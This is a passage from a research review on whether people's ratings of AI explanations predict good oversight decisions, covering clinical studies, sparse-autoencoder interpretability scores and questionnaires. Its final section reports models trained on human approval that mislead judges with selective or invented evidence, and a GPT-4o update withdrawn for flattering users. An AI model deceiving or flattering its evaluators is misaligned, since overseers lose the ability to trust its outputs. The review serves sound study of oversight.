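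Ratings and diagnoses therefore agreed at the bottom of the scale. But even with the top-rated explanation, 32% of diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. Across all methods, participants trusted about half of the AI's false diagnoses. With only two diagnoses per method, the difficulty of particular images could explain much of the difference between methods.

The understandability ratings are hard to interpret. Participants gave "no explanation" 3.24, half a point more than heatmaps, though they can hardly have learned more about the AI from no explanation than from a heatmap. They also gave "no explanation" the lowest score for completeness, so they were probably rating understandability by how easy the screen was to read.

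### When ratings stand in for decisions

Some studies draw conclusions about oversight directly from experts' ratings. Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026), in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, had ten radiologists judge how far lung cancers had spread. Each radiologist staged three patients alone, then saw an AI's recommendation, then an explanation. The explanations were a heatmap, a plot of the general concepts the AI used, and a decision tree showing its full procedure. The researchers had altered one of the three recommendations to provoke a disagreement.

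The radiologists rated all three kinds of explanation as useful for accepting or rejecting the AI's recommendation, with median ratings of 3.5 to 4 out of 5. Baskerville and colleagues conclude that explanations give clinicians meaningful information for oversight, in line with the EU's AI Act. However, their significance test compared the ratings with 1, the lowest point on the scale, so even ratings of 2 would have counted as evidence of usefulness.

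Only one radiologist changed a staging after seeing an explanation. The explanations may still have been useful, because an explanation can also help a radiologist keep a correct staging. But the study did not test whether the radiologists made better decisions with explanations, which a hospital would need to know.

In the interviews, the plots of general concepts often revealed flaws in the AI's logic, such as judging a tumour's spread only by its distance from the original tumour. Radiologists often blamed the explanation for these flaws instead of the AI, and most of them ranked this kind of explanation last. A hospital that dropped the lowest-ranked explanation would have lost one that exposed the AI's mistakes. There was a hint of the same problem in Law and colleagues' chatbot experiment, where citations no longer scored higher than code on rated understanding once they had revealed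 errors.

Developers also use experts' ratings to support new products. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, a paper on detecting irregular heartbeats, describes a survey of 12 cardiologists as "strong validation" of its explanations, though not as clinical validation. Eleven of the 12 agreed that the system's reports increased their trust, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. These answers may help predict whether cardiologists will adopt the system, but not whether they will notice its errors.

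Within a single study, ratings can also predict the better option for one design choice but not for another. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) gave eight sleep specialists AI help with marking brief awakenings in overnight recordings. The specialists overwhelmingly preferred help with explanations, and explanations improved their median performance at finding awakenings by about 30% when they used the AI to check their finished work. But most of them preferred to have the AI's help from the start, which was faster but gave less accurate counts than using it as a later check. As with the fraud analysts, speed seems to have influenced their preferences.

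### Rating agreement instead of quality

Experts can check an explanation against what they know, but they may also give high ratings to whatever agrees with their own opinion. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who used an AI tool for detecting bleeding in the brain. In the survey, 50.8% said they trusted the AI when it agreed with their reading, and only 3.1% said they did when it disagreed.

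The clinicians in the 2024 melanoma study showed the same pattern case by case. They gave the AI's diagnosis an average trust rating of 7.55 out of 10 when they agreed with it and 4.8 when they disagreed. Their agreement was some evidence that the AI was right, and the published averages allow a rough estimate of how much. If *w* is the share of the AI's diagnoses that were wrong, and clinicians accepted a share *b* of those, then

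agreement with the AI − accuracy = *w* × (2*b* − 1).

Before the explanations appeared, clinicians agreed with the AI 77.1% of the time, were right 72.3% of the time and accepted 63% of its wrong diagnoses. So *w* is about 0.048 / 0.26, or 18%. Out of 100 diagnoses, then:

1. The AI got about 18 wrong. Clinicians accepted 11 of these and rejected seven.
2. They agreed with 77 diagnoses in total, so about 66 of those were right, or 85%.
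3. They disagreed with 23 in total, so about 16 of those were right, or 70%.

The AI was therefore right more often when clinicians trusted it more. But when they disagreed with it and gave it low trust, it was still right about 70% of the time, so low trust justified looking at the case again but not overruling the AI. Overruling could be the better choice for a more accurate clinician or with a less accurate AI.

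Clinicians' trust in the AI seems to have depended much less on the content of its explanations than on whether they agreed with its diagnosis. Chanda and colleagues compared the features each clinician picked out when working alone with those the AI named. Among cases where both reached the same diagnosis, trust was barely higher when their reasons overlapped more (a correlation of 0.09). The correlation was 0.23 when both diagnosed melanoma and −0.10 when both diagnosed a mole. The AI often explained a mole as a "melanoma simulator", a label many of the clinicians disagreed with.

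### Knowing about machine learning

Knowing how to build a machine learning model does not guarantee that someone can read explanations of it correctly. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists use two popular tools for explaining models and then surveyed 197 more. The data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. If a developer had asked them whether they understood the charts, they could easily have said yes with confidence.

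In *The Who in XAI*, Upol Ehsan and colleagues compared people with and without a background in AI. Both groups put unwarranted faith in explanations that consisted of numbers, but for different reasons. Each group also used explanations in ways the designers had not intended. The two groups could therefore give a display similar average ratings while interpreting it quite differently, so ratings from AI specialists cannot replace ratings from the people who will use it.

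People who know the task may lack basic knowledge about AI. About two thirds of the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment did not know that AI models could be systematically biased. A clinician who has never considered that a model might diagnose pneumonia from a patient's age has little reason to check a heatmap for signs of that bias.

Knowledge of the explanation method may be the easiest of the three to teach. People learned it from Xuan and colleagues' chatbot but did not find the explanations significantly easier to understand. If professionals respond similarly, training could improve their oversight without raising their understandability ratings.

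### Experts and wrong explanations

The argument for trusting experts' ratings is strongest when an explanation contains a mistake that experts can recognise. Katelyn Morrison and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, where 136 people with varying knowledge of birds identified species with help from an AI whose explanations were sometimes wrong. People's expertise and the quality of the explanations both affected how they relied on the AI and how well they did with it.

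In *Don't Be Fooled*, a study with 160 participants, Philipp Spitzer and colleagues (2025) found that wrong explanations of correct AI advice made people perform worse while they had the AI's help. They also performed worse afterwards, because they had learned faulty reasoning from the explanations. An overseer who is still learning the job could therefore lose some of the knowledge needed to judge later explanations.

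A reader who spots every mistake in an explanation can still be misled about the answer, because a correct explanation can accompany wrong advice. An accurate description of an X-ray, for instance, can come with a wrong diagnosis. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of clinical decision support, found that explanations helped when they and the AI's advice were both correct or both incorrect. Flawed explanations of correct advice lowered people's performance, and correct explanations of wrong advice misled people into accepting it.

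In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, an AI is right in 80. Its explanation is sound in 72 of those 80 and in 12 of the 20 cases where it is wrong. An expert who judges every explanation correctly will rate 84 as sound, and the AI will be right in 86% of those cases, compared with half of the other 16. The expert's ratings therefore help identify errors, but someone who accepts every answer with a sound explanation will still miss 12 of the 20 errors. If explanations were equally likely to be sound whether the AI was right or wrong, even perfect ratings would not help identify errors.

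### Are experts' ratings better predictors?

The most direct test would compare how strongly ratings correlate with decisions among experts and among lay people. None of the studies of professionals described here reports that comparison. Gaube's X-ray experiment comes closest because it gives ratings and accuracy separately for radiologists and other doctors. Radiologists rated the advice 0.24 points higher overall, and all of it was correct, so their ratings were slightly nearer the truth. But the study does not show whether the radiologists who gave higher ratings also made more accurate decisions.

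The number of participants needed helps to explain the gap. If the correlation were 0.2 among lay people and 0.4 among experts, a large improvement, researchers would need about 325 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if their measures were noisy. Prinster and colleagues' study had 132 radiologists, and the fraud experiments used the only three analysts available.

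Studies also conflict on who benefits from explanations. Marks on X-rays significantly helped doctors who were not radiologists, but did not significantly help radiologists. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians with more experience of examining lesions gained slightly more from explanations (a correlation of 0.20), while the 2025 study found no link with years in the job (−0.08). The content of the explanations may account for some of these differences. A mark on an X-ray often shows radiologists something they can see for themselves, whereas a list of technical features is most useful to someone who knows the terms. Palod and colleagues' exam study also suggested that people who already knew how to solve a problem had little to gain from a reasoning trace.

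Researchers could learn more from a small number of experts by comparing cases instead of people. The three analysts in Amarasinghe and colleagues' study made 3,500 decisions and rated their confidence after each one, enough to test whether an analyst was right more often when sure. Experts would also have to record their own answer before seeing the AI's, as the clinicians in the 2024 melanoma study did, so that researchers could separate the quality of an explanation from the expert's agreement with the AI. Researchers could then take only the cases where the expert's first answer matched the AI's, and test whether experts rated the explanation lower when that answer was wrong.

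## Ratings of explanations of a network's internal parts

The explanations so far describe a system's outputs or its overall behaviour. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what individual parts of a neural network respond to. This could help an overseer when other explanations leave something out. For example, Lakkaraju and Bastani's law students trusted a bail model whose description hid its use of race. If that model had been a neural network, someone might have found a part that responded to race. But that person would still have had to understand what the part did, and researchers often judge such understanding by how clear the part's meaning seems.

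### From neurons to features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a list of numbers called activations, which every layer recalculates. A neuron is one position in that list. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many neurons. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept a person could name.

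The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied one to a model that sorts news articles by topic:

1. They ran articles through the model and recorded 768 activations for each token at one layer.
2. They trained the SAE to reproduce those 768 numbers from a middle layer of 6,144 units, of which only eight could be active for any one token.
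3. They treated each of the 6,144 units as a feature and collected the pieces of text that activated it most strongly.
4. A person could then look for what those pieces had in common. One feature, for example, was active on sports statistics.

Other SAEs have no fixed limit on the number of active features. In the standard version, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe it, training penalises activity instead:

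h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

Here x is the list of activations, h is the list of features and x̂ is the reconstruction. ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros, and training adjusts the weights W and b to make the loss small. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error and the second is the total activity of the features, so a larger λ leaves fewer of them active. Neither part depends on whether a feature makes sense to a person, so researchers have to test that separately.

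### Scoring a description

In the simplest test, a person looks at the examples that activate a feature most and says whether the examples share a pattern, or rates their own confidence about what the feature represents.

The alternative is to use the description to predict where the feature will be active. In SAEBench, a language model does this in four steps:

1. It reads texts that activate the feature and writes a short description.
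2. The researchers assemble new texts, some that activate the feature and some chosen at random.
3. Using only the description, the language model predicts which of the new texts activate the feature.
4. The score is the share of predictions that are correct.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a finer-grained version, in which the model predicts the feature's activity on each token and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

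People can take the same kind of test, but rarely on the same scale. In *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), a language model judged 5,000 pairs of images for each combination of dataset and vision model. *SAEExplainer* (2026) used three human annotators, who each read descriptions of 50 features and chose which of two texts activated each one. The two texts were similar in meaning, which makes the test harder than one with random texts. The description "sport" is enough to tell a match report from a recipe, but not from an article about a player's contract. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) began with 21 participants and tested two features.

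This is forward simulation applied to a part of a model, and it can reveal a mistake that a rating would not. Someone might rate "sports statistics" as a clear description of a feature that actually responds to any list of numbers. Testing the description on a few new texts containing share prices would show that it was wrong.

A description can pass the test and still be a poor guide in practice, because most features are rarely active. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured an average score of about 84% for a widely used SAE. Suppose someone with a description is right about 84% of the texts that activate a feature and 84% of those that don't, and the feature is active in one text in 100. Out of 10,000 texts, they will pick out 84 of the 100 active ones but also 1,584 of the other 9,900, so only about 5% of the texts they pick will activate the feature.

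### Automated scores and usefulness

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with better descriptions are also more useful for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by amplifying a feature. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models. Language models did all the judging, so the results are not direct evidence about people.

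To steer with a feature, the researchers add its direction to the activations while the model writes:

steered x = x + α × m × v

The direction v comes from the SAE, m sets the scale (for example, the feature's highest activation) and α sets the strength. Amplifying a feature for cake should make the model write about cake. A language model then gives the text three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero.

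Interpretability and steering scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.298. This means that when two SAEs differed on both scores, the one with the better interpretability score also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wang and colleagues call this relatively weak, but it hides large differences between SAEs with few active features and SAEs with many:

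| Active features per token | Correlation (tau) | How often the more interpretable SAE steered better |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 | 0.54 | 77% |
| About 80 | 0.35 | 68% |
| About 160 | 0.18 | 59% |
| About 320 | 0.18 | 59% |
| About 520 | −0.22 | 39% |
| About 820 | −0.05 | 48% |

The percentages follow from the correlations. Each row covers only 15 SAEs, and only the first correlation is statistically significant. But Karvonen and colleagues note that researchers typically use SAEs with 20 to 200 active features. The interpretability score may be a fairly good guide to steering at the sparser end of that range.

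Steering also mostly failed, with average scores for the three models between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2. A text that gets any points for each quality scores at least 1, so more than four in five texts must have scored zero. With so few successes, chance may have weakened the correlation.

Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word when amplified, which at least doubled the average steering scores. They report that the link with interpretability disappeared among these more effective features, with a correlation of −0.07. However, they correlated interpretability with the percentage gain from selecting features, not with how well the selected features steered. If selection raises one SAE's score from 0.2 to 0.4 and another's from 0.1 to 0.3, the first still steers better, although the second has the larger percentage gain. The result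 therefore doesn't show that interpretability stops mattering among well-chosen features.

Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs on eight measures and warn that SAEs that improve on standard measures do not reliably do better on practical tasks. The warning is mainly about how accurately an SAE reproduces activations, but one comparison involves interpretability. As the number of features increased, interpretability scores generally rose, but most SAE designs got worse at a task quite close to oversight. In that task, a classifier has learned to identify people's professions partly from their gender. The researchers switch off the features most closely tied to gender and measure how much this improves the classifier's accuracy on profession. Only one design, which learns broad and narrow concepts together, generally improved on both measures as features were added.

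Chanin's audit casts doubt on that comparison. Scores on the gender task fell as some SAEs received more training, so a barely trained SAE can look better on this measure than a fully trained one. The interpretability score varied much less when Chanin repeated the test. But Chanin could not check whether it was accurate, because the known features in the artificial data had no meanings that a language model could describe.

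A more basic problem is that a clear feature may have nothing to do with anything the network has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that, in many settings, SAEs trained on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, got interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. This is probably because even a random network responds differently to different words, so a feature can track a word even if the network doesn't use that feature for anything. A good score shows that a description matches when a feature is active, but an overseer also needs to know whether the feature affects the model's decisions.

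### What people see in neurons

People also find meaning in random parts of a network. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the language model BERT. The sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels described people taking out objects such as a document or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who had seen only the Quora questions could have described the neuron clearly and confidently, but the description would have been wrong for the sentences from Wikipedia and novels.

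The researchers then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets had most activated a neuron. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets from neurons (80%) and in four of 29 random sets (14%). But they also found a pattern in 27 of 33 sets that had most activated a random combination of neurons (82%). On average, each neuron had about 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

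The patterns the annotators saw were real. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction will have something in common. But it would be a mistake to assume that the same pattern holds for other kinds of text. Testing the song description on new Quora questions would not reveal this mistake, because the description would probably predict the neuron's activity on those quite well. A prediction test is therefore informative only about the kinds of input it includes, and an overseer may encounter others.

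In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran a much larger test of how well people can predict a unit's activation. More than 1,900 crowd workers saw images that strongly or weakly activated a unit in a vision model, then chose which of two new images activated it more. Across nine models and 767 units, the workers were right about 80% of the time when the examples were natural images. The new images were the most extreme available. When the researchers used images from around the top 1% of a unit's range instead, accuracy fell sharply, and it fell almost to chance when the examples were computer-generated. Units that people understood well in the easier test were not necessarily easy to predict in the harder one.

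This kind of test can at least show which explanations work better. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) tested 174 participants and found that one method of generating example images helped people predict a unit's response better than an older method did.

Even the 80% partly reflects people ruling out the wrong picture. If the weakly activating examples all show corn, for instance, a person can rule out the new picture of corn without knowing what the unit responds to. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test for two of the models, replacing the strongly activating examples with nearly uninformative ones, and people still got 60.0% and 53.6% right. Its team overlaps with the one behind the saliency-map experiments on huskies and wolves.

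The team therefore designed a test without a wrong option to rule out. People saw examples of an SAE feature and clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image. In a separate task, they described features in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covered 377 people and six vision models:

| Model | Locating the feature (chance = 50) | Agreement between people's descriptions | Confidence |
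|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but they were worst at locating those features and agreed least about what they meant. Someone who chose a model by confidence would have picked the one people understood worst on both measures.

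That mismatch depends on one model, DINOv2. The rank correlation between confidence and success at locating features is only 0.09 across all six models, but it would be 0.9 without DINOv2. Colin and colleagues also report correlations of 0.34 between confidence and how well a description matched the feature's images, as scored by an AI model, and 0.30 between confidence and agreement. Correlating the six models' averages gives 0.26 and −0.20 instead, so the reported figures probably compare individual features. If so, confidence was a modest guide to which features people had described well, even though choosing a model by confidence would have meant choosing the wrong one.

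### People looking for faulty models

In the experiments closest to real oversight, people approved or rejected a whole model. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) had 54 people act as quality testers for a company selling software that recognises dog breeds. The participants saw the model's predictions with one of three kinds of heatmap and said on a scale of 1 to 5 whether they would recommend selling the model. The heatmaps explained the model's outputs, not its internal parts.

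The median recommendations were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on the background of the picture. Most participants said the heatmaps for the second model did not highlight what they expected, yet some recommended it anyway. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify faulty models from heatmaps and relied mainly on the predictions. But two of the three medians fell by two points, so many people seem to have noticed a problem.

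*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), a second experiment by the same lead researchers, added an explanation of a network's internal activity called concept activation. This method finds the direction in the network's activations that corresponds to a concept a person has chosen, such as stripes, then measures how much the model's prediction depends on it. The 200 participants saw concept scores, heatmaps, the training images that had most influenced the prediction, or no explanation. The researchers warned some of them that the model might rely on an irrelevant cue.

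| Median recommendation, out of 5 | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers conclude that no explanation was effective without a warning, and that with a warning, only people who saw concept scores rejected the faulty model. However, the warning lowered those people's median ratings of both models equally, so the faulty model stayed one point below the sound one. The warning seems to have made them more cautious but no better at telling the two models apart, although medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to be sure.

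Another drawback of concept activation is that someone must think of the right concept before testing it. SAEs find features without that step, so they might reveal a flaw nobody suspected. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) suggests that some other explanations might do so too, but it relies on an automated measure rather than people's judgements.

Kerrigan and colleagues tried something like this search with the news classifier. They built a tool that ranks features by how often the model is wrong when they are active, and five PhD students explored it for half an hour each. The students generally liked the tool and found the rankings helpful. But some found features with high error rates and could not tell from the short extracts whether the model was wrong or the article was mislabeled. They could also enter their own text to see whether it activated a feature, and sometimes a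 copied extract did not reproduce the original activity. This check could warn users that they had misunderstood a feature, which a rating of how clear it seemed would not do. The study collected opinions and did not measure whether the students found the model's real weaknesses.

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students marked which of a model's concepts were irrelevant cues. The study's models base their decisions on concepts that people can inspect, so nobody has to extract features afterwards.

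No known experiment has had people rate descriptions of SAE features and then use them to accept or reject a model's outputs, find a planted flaw or predict the whole model's behavior. The 2022 dog-breed experiment could test this with only a few changes. Researchers could show participants descriptions of the features that most affect the model's predictions, including the irrelevant cue, and ask how clear each description is before asking whether they would recommend the model. They could then check whether participants who found the cue's description clear were more likely to reject the faulty model, and whether they still approved the sound one.

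## How much weight a rating can carry

Many of the ratings described so far came from one or two statements that researchers wrote for a single experiment. A validated questionnaire should be more trustworthy, but validation can establish different things. A questionnaire has internal consistency if people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with the others. It has predictive validity if its score predicts something outside the questionnaire, such as how many of an AI's errors people catch.

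Researchers usually measure internal consistency with Cronbach's alpha. For *k* statements with an average correlation of *r̄*, it is approximately

α = *k* × *r̄* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r̄*).

Six statements with an average correlation of 0.80 have a Cronbach's alpha of 0.96, and researchers often treat anything above 0.7 as adequate. A high alpha shows that the statements measure the same thing, but not what that thing is. The correlations between the five ratings in Baer and colleagues' chart experiment imply an alpha of at least 0.90, yet many of the people who said they understood the AI predicted it little better than chance.

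### Four questionnaires and their evidence

In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues introduced the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. They define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand the system, so the score is close to rated understandability. People rate eight statements, such as "This explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works is satisfying". Other statements cover whether the explanation seems complete and whether it lets the person judge when to trust the system.

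To check the content, 35 people at a meeting of researchers on explainable AI judged whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary. Many found a ninth statement, about irrelevant details, confusing, and the researchers dropped it. Alpha was 0.86. Eight students and junior researchers then rated good and bad explanations of familiar technologies such as cruise control. The bad ones were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. Good explanations scored 42.75 on average and bad ones 30.00, a large difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. (Eight five-point statements can add up to only 40, so the volunteers may have answered a different version.)

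Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid. Their evidence suggests it can separate a decent explanation from an obviously poor one, but nobody in either test had to use an explanation to do anything. They assume, without testing either step, that satisfying explanations lead to a good understanding of the system and that this understanding leads to good performance.

*Measures for explainable AI* (2023) later presented the scale with seven statements, leaving out the one about judging when to trust the system, which was the closest to an oversight decision. The paper warns that people may feel satisfied when their understanding is "piecemeal or flawed", and lists tests that could reveal this, such as having people predict the system's output or find planted mistakes in an explanation. Researchers still use versions with eight statements, for example in *Explaining AI Without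 Code* (2026) and in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), where alpha was 0.75.

There is even less evidence for the System Causability Scale. Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, modelled its ten statements on a well-known questionnaire about how easy software is to use. One is "I did not need support to understand the explanations". The score is the sum of the ten ratings divided by 50. The only data are one doctor's ratings of a tool for estimating heart disease risk, which scored 0.86. The lowest possible score is 0.20, and answering "neutral" throughout gives 0.60, so 0.86 is less favourable than it looks. Holzinger and colleagues reported neither an alpha nor any test of performance.

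*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) treats 0.68 as an average score on the scale. This figure seems to come from the software questionnaire, where 68 out of 100 is average but scoring starts from zero. For the scale's Italian version, Attanasio and Mortezapour (*Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, 2025) asked 15 experts which statements were necessary and five students whether the wording was clear. They dropped the statement that most people would quickly learn to understand the explanations, because only about half the experts considered it necessary. They left the scale's reliability over time to later research.

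Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared questionnaire scores with performance. They combined and extended earlier scales into 30 statements, such as "I understood the agent's reasoning". Their 286 crowd workers answered common-sense questions with advice from a virtual agent that was wrong on five of the 14 main questions. Each worker saw either one of seven kinds of explanation or none. Higher scores went with higher accuracy, but the correlation was only 0.15, compared with 0.56 for trust. Scores were not significantly linked to how often people accepted the agent's advice, whether right or wrong.

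Even the correlation of 0.15 may overstate what the questionnaire can predict. As in the pension experiment, participants saw the right answer after every question and gave their ratings only at the end, when they knew how well they had done.

The average scores are also odd. On a scale from 30 to 210, where 120 is neutral, people who had seen no explanations gave an average of 158, higher than the 145 from people who saw the probability of each answer and not far below the top average of 177, for counterfactual explanations. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers had written all the explanations themselves, so there was no reasoning by the agent to understand. Silva and colleagues also made a version with 14 statements, whose three parts have alphas of 0.81 to 0.83, but left its validation to future work.

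The most carefully developed questionnaire measures how predictable a system seems. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, started with 60 candidate statements and used expert reviews, interviews and a study of 200 people to reduce them to six. One is "I can tell which responses the system will likely give". Participants in the study saw how a fictional system sorted coloured shapes into two classes. Alpha was 0.96, and scores varied with how predictable the researchers had made the system.

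Another 200 people saw a simple program classify restaurant reviews as positive or negative. They predicted how it would classify new sentences, then filled in the questionnaire. The questionnaire's alpha was 0.87, but the correlation between its score and correct predictions was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Scores on an older questionnaire that also covers transparency and understandability were not significantly linked to correct predictions either.

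Schuff and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their score predicts performance, based on a statistical model that holds trust, time spent and other factors constant. In that model, people who felt better able to predict the program did predict it somewhat better, while people who trusted it more predicted it worse. The two feelings tend to go together (a correlation of 0.56), so their opposite links with performance could largely cancel out. Matschak and colleagues found a similar pattern among people judging used cars. If the pattern is real, a developer could learn something about performance by measuring both feelings, but almost nothing from the predictability score alone.

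The review experiment also shows how a good questionnaire can fail in a new setting. When the researchers added random noise to the program, people predicted it less well but did not rate it as significantly less predictable. Each noisy group had only 25 people, so the study could have missed a moderate drop in ratings. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people relied on their own opinion of each review. They could not do this with meaningless shapes, but overseers might do it with their cases, since they usually have opinions about them.

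| Questionnaire | Internal consistency (alpha) | Evidence that the score predicts behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | 0.86 | None in the original validation |
| System Causability Scale | Not reported | None in the original paper |
| Silva and colleagues' survey | 0.81 to 0.83 (parts of the short version) | Correlation of 0.15 with accuracy (full version), none found with accepting advice |
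| Perceived System Predictability | 0.96 and 0.87 | Correlation of 0.05 with correct predictions, positive link after adjusting for trust and other factors |

### Studies that stop at the rating

Despite these weak links, some researchers measure understanding only by asking people whether they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, 128 people looked at seven charts that explained AI systems, with and without text written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. After each chart, they rated the statement "I understand how the model works". The average rating was 3.61 out of 5 without the text and 3.96 with it.

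The study had no comprehension questions and no errors for people to find. It measured behaviour only by the time people spent on each page. They spent about 5% longer on pages with the text, but this difference could be due to chance. Since the text gave people much more to read, some may have skimmed it.

One of the texts shows how a rating could rise without better understanding. It accompanied a heatmap of a circuit board and ended by reporting that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That result is a good reason to think well of the system, but it doesn't help anyone read the heatmap. Rated understanding rose by 0.53 points for this chart, more than for any other. The text also explained what the colours meant and where to look, so people may have learned something useful. The researchers say the gains could reflect either real understanding or an illusion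 of it, and recommend testing comprehension, error detection and reliance in high-stakes settings.

### Choosing between two designs

Suppose a developer has two explanation designs and picks the one with the higher rating. If ratings and performance are both normally distributed across possible designs and have a correlation of *r*, the differences between two random designs will have the same correlation. The chance that the better-rated design also performs better is then

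1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π,

with the arcsine in radians.

| Correlation | Chance that the better-rated design is better |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 52% |
| 0.15 | 55% |
| 0.24 | 58% |
| 0.43 | 64% |
| 0.71 | 75% |
| 0.95 | 90% |

The strongest correlation in Baer and colleagues' experiment averaged 0.24 across all groups and was 0.43 among people who saw fully correct heatmaps. At those values, choosing by rating would be wrong about four times in ten, compared with five in ten for a coin toss.

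These figures are only an illustration, because the correlations come from comparing people and the developer is comparing designs. The correlation between designs could be much higher, since averaging over many people removes differences in how generously they rate. For example, in Cheng and colleagues' experiment with the admission algorithm, ratings put all five displays in the right order. The correlation could also be negative, as in the invented example of the fluent and terse designs.

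The formula also counts every wrong choice equally, although picking the worse of two nearly identical designs does little harm. Under the same assumptions, choosing by rating improves on random choice, on average, by *r* times as much as choosing by a perfect test of performance would. With a correlation of 0.24, the developer gets about a quarter of the possible improvement, regardless of the number of designs.

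A very small test of performance can identify the better of two designs as well as a rating can. Suppose people accept 50% of an AI's wrong answers with one design and 60% with another, and accept its right answers equally often with both. A developer collects seven judgements of wrong answers for each design and picks the design with fewer accepted errors, tossing a coin to break ties. The developer will pick the better design about 65% of the time, slightly more often than with a rating that has a correlation of 0.43. With 80 judgements for each design, the figure is about 90%. Smaller differences between designs take more data to detect.

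### When developers aim for high ratings

A correlation between ratings and performance applies to explanations that people wrote or generated without trying to raise the rating. It may no longer hold once developers start rewarding high ratings.

Suppose the usefulness of an explanation depends only on its content, while its rating is the sum of content and polish. If content and polish vary equally and independently, the correlation between rating and usefulness is 0.71, and the better-rated of two designs is more useful 75% of the time. Now suppose the developer rewrites one design to raise its polish by two standard deviations without changing its content. That design will get the higher rating 84% of the time, and the better-rated design will be more useful only 63% of the time, even though people rate exactly as they did before.

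Training a language model on human approval can have the same effect on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. The training rewards anything that raises approval, including ways of making wrong answers look right.

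Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. People had a few minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages, or its solutions to programming problems. Training the model on human approval made it more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. The trained model supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Its programs also became harder to read, so approval can rise while understandability falls.

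The size of that effect is now in doubt. In a later post on the research forum LessWrong, reviewers of the study's code attributed much of the result to bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and did not find the effect again.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and that this had probably weakened the part of the training that limited flattery. Users in small trials had liked the update, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

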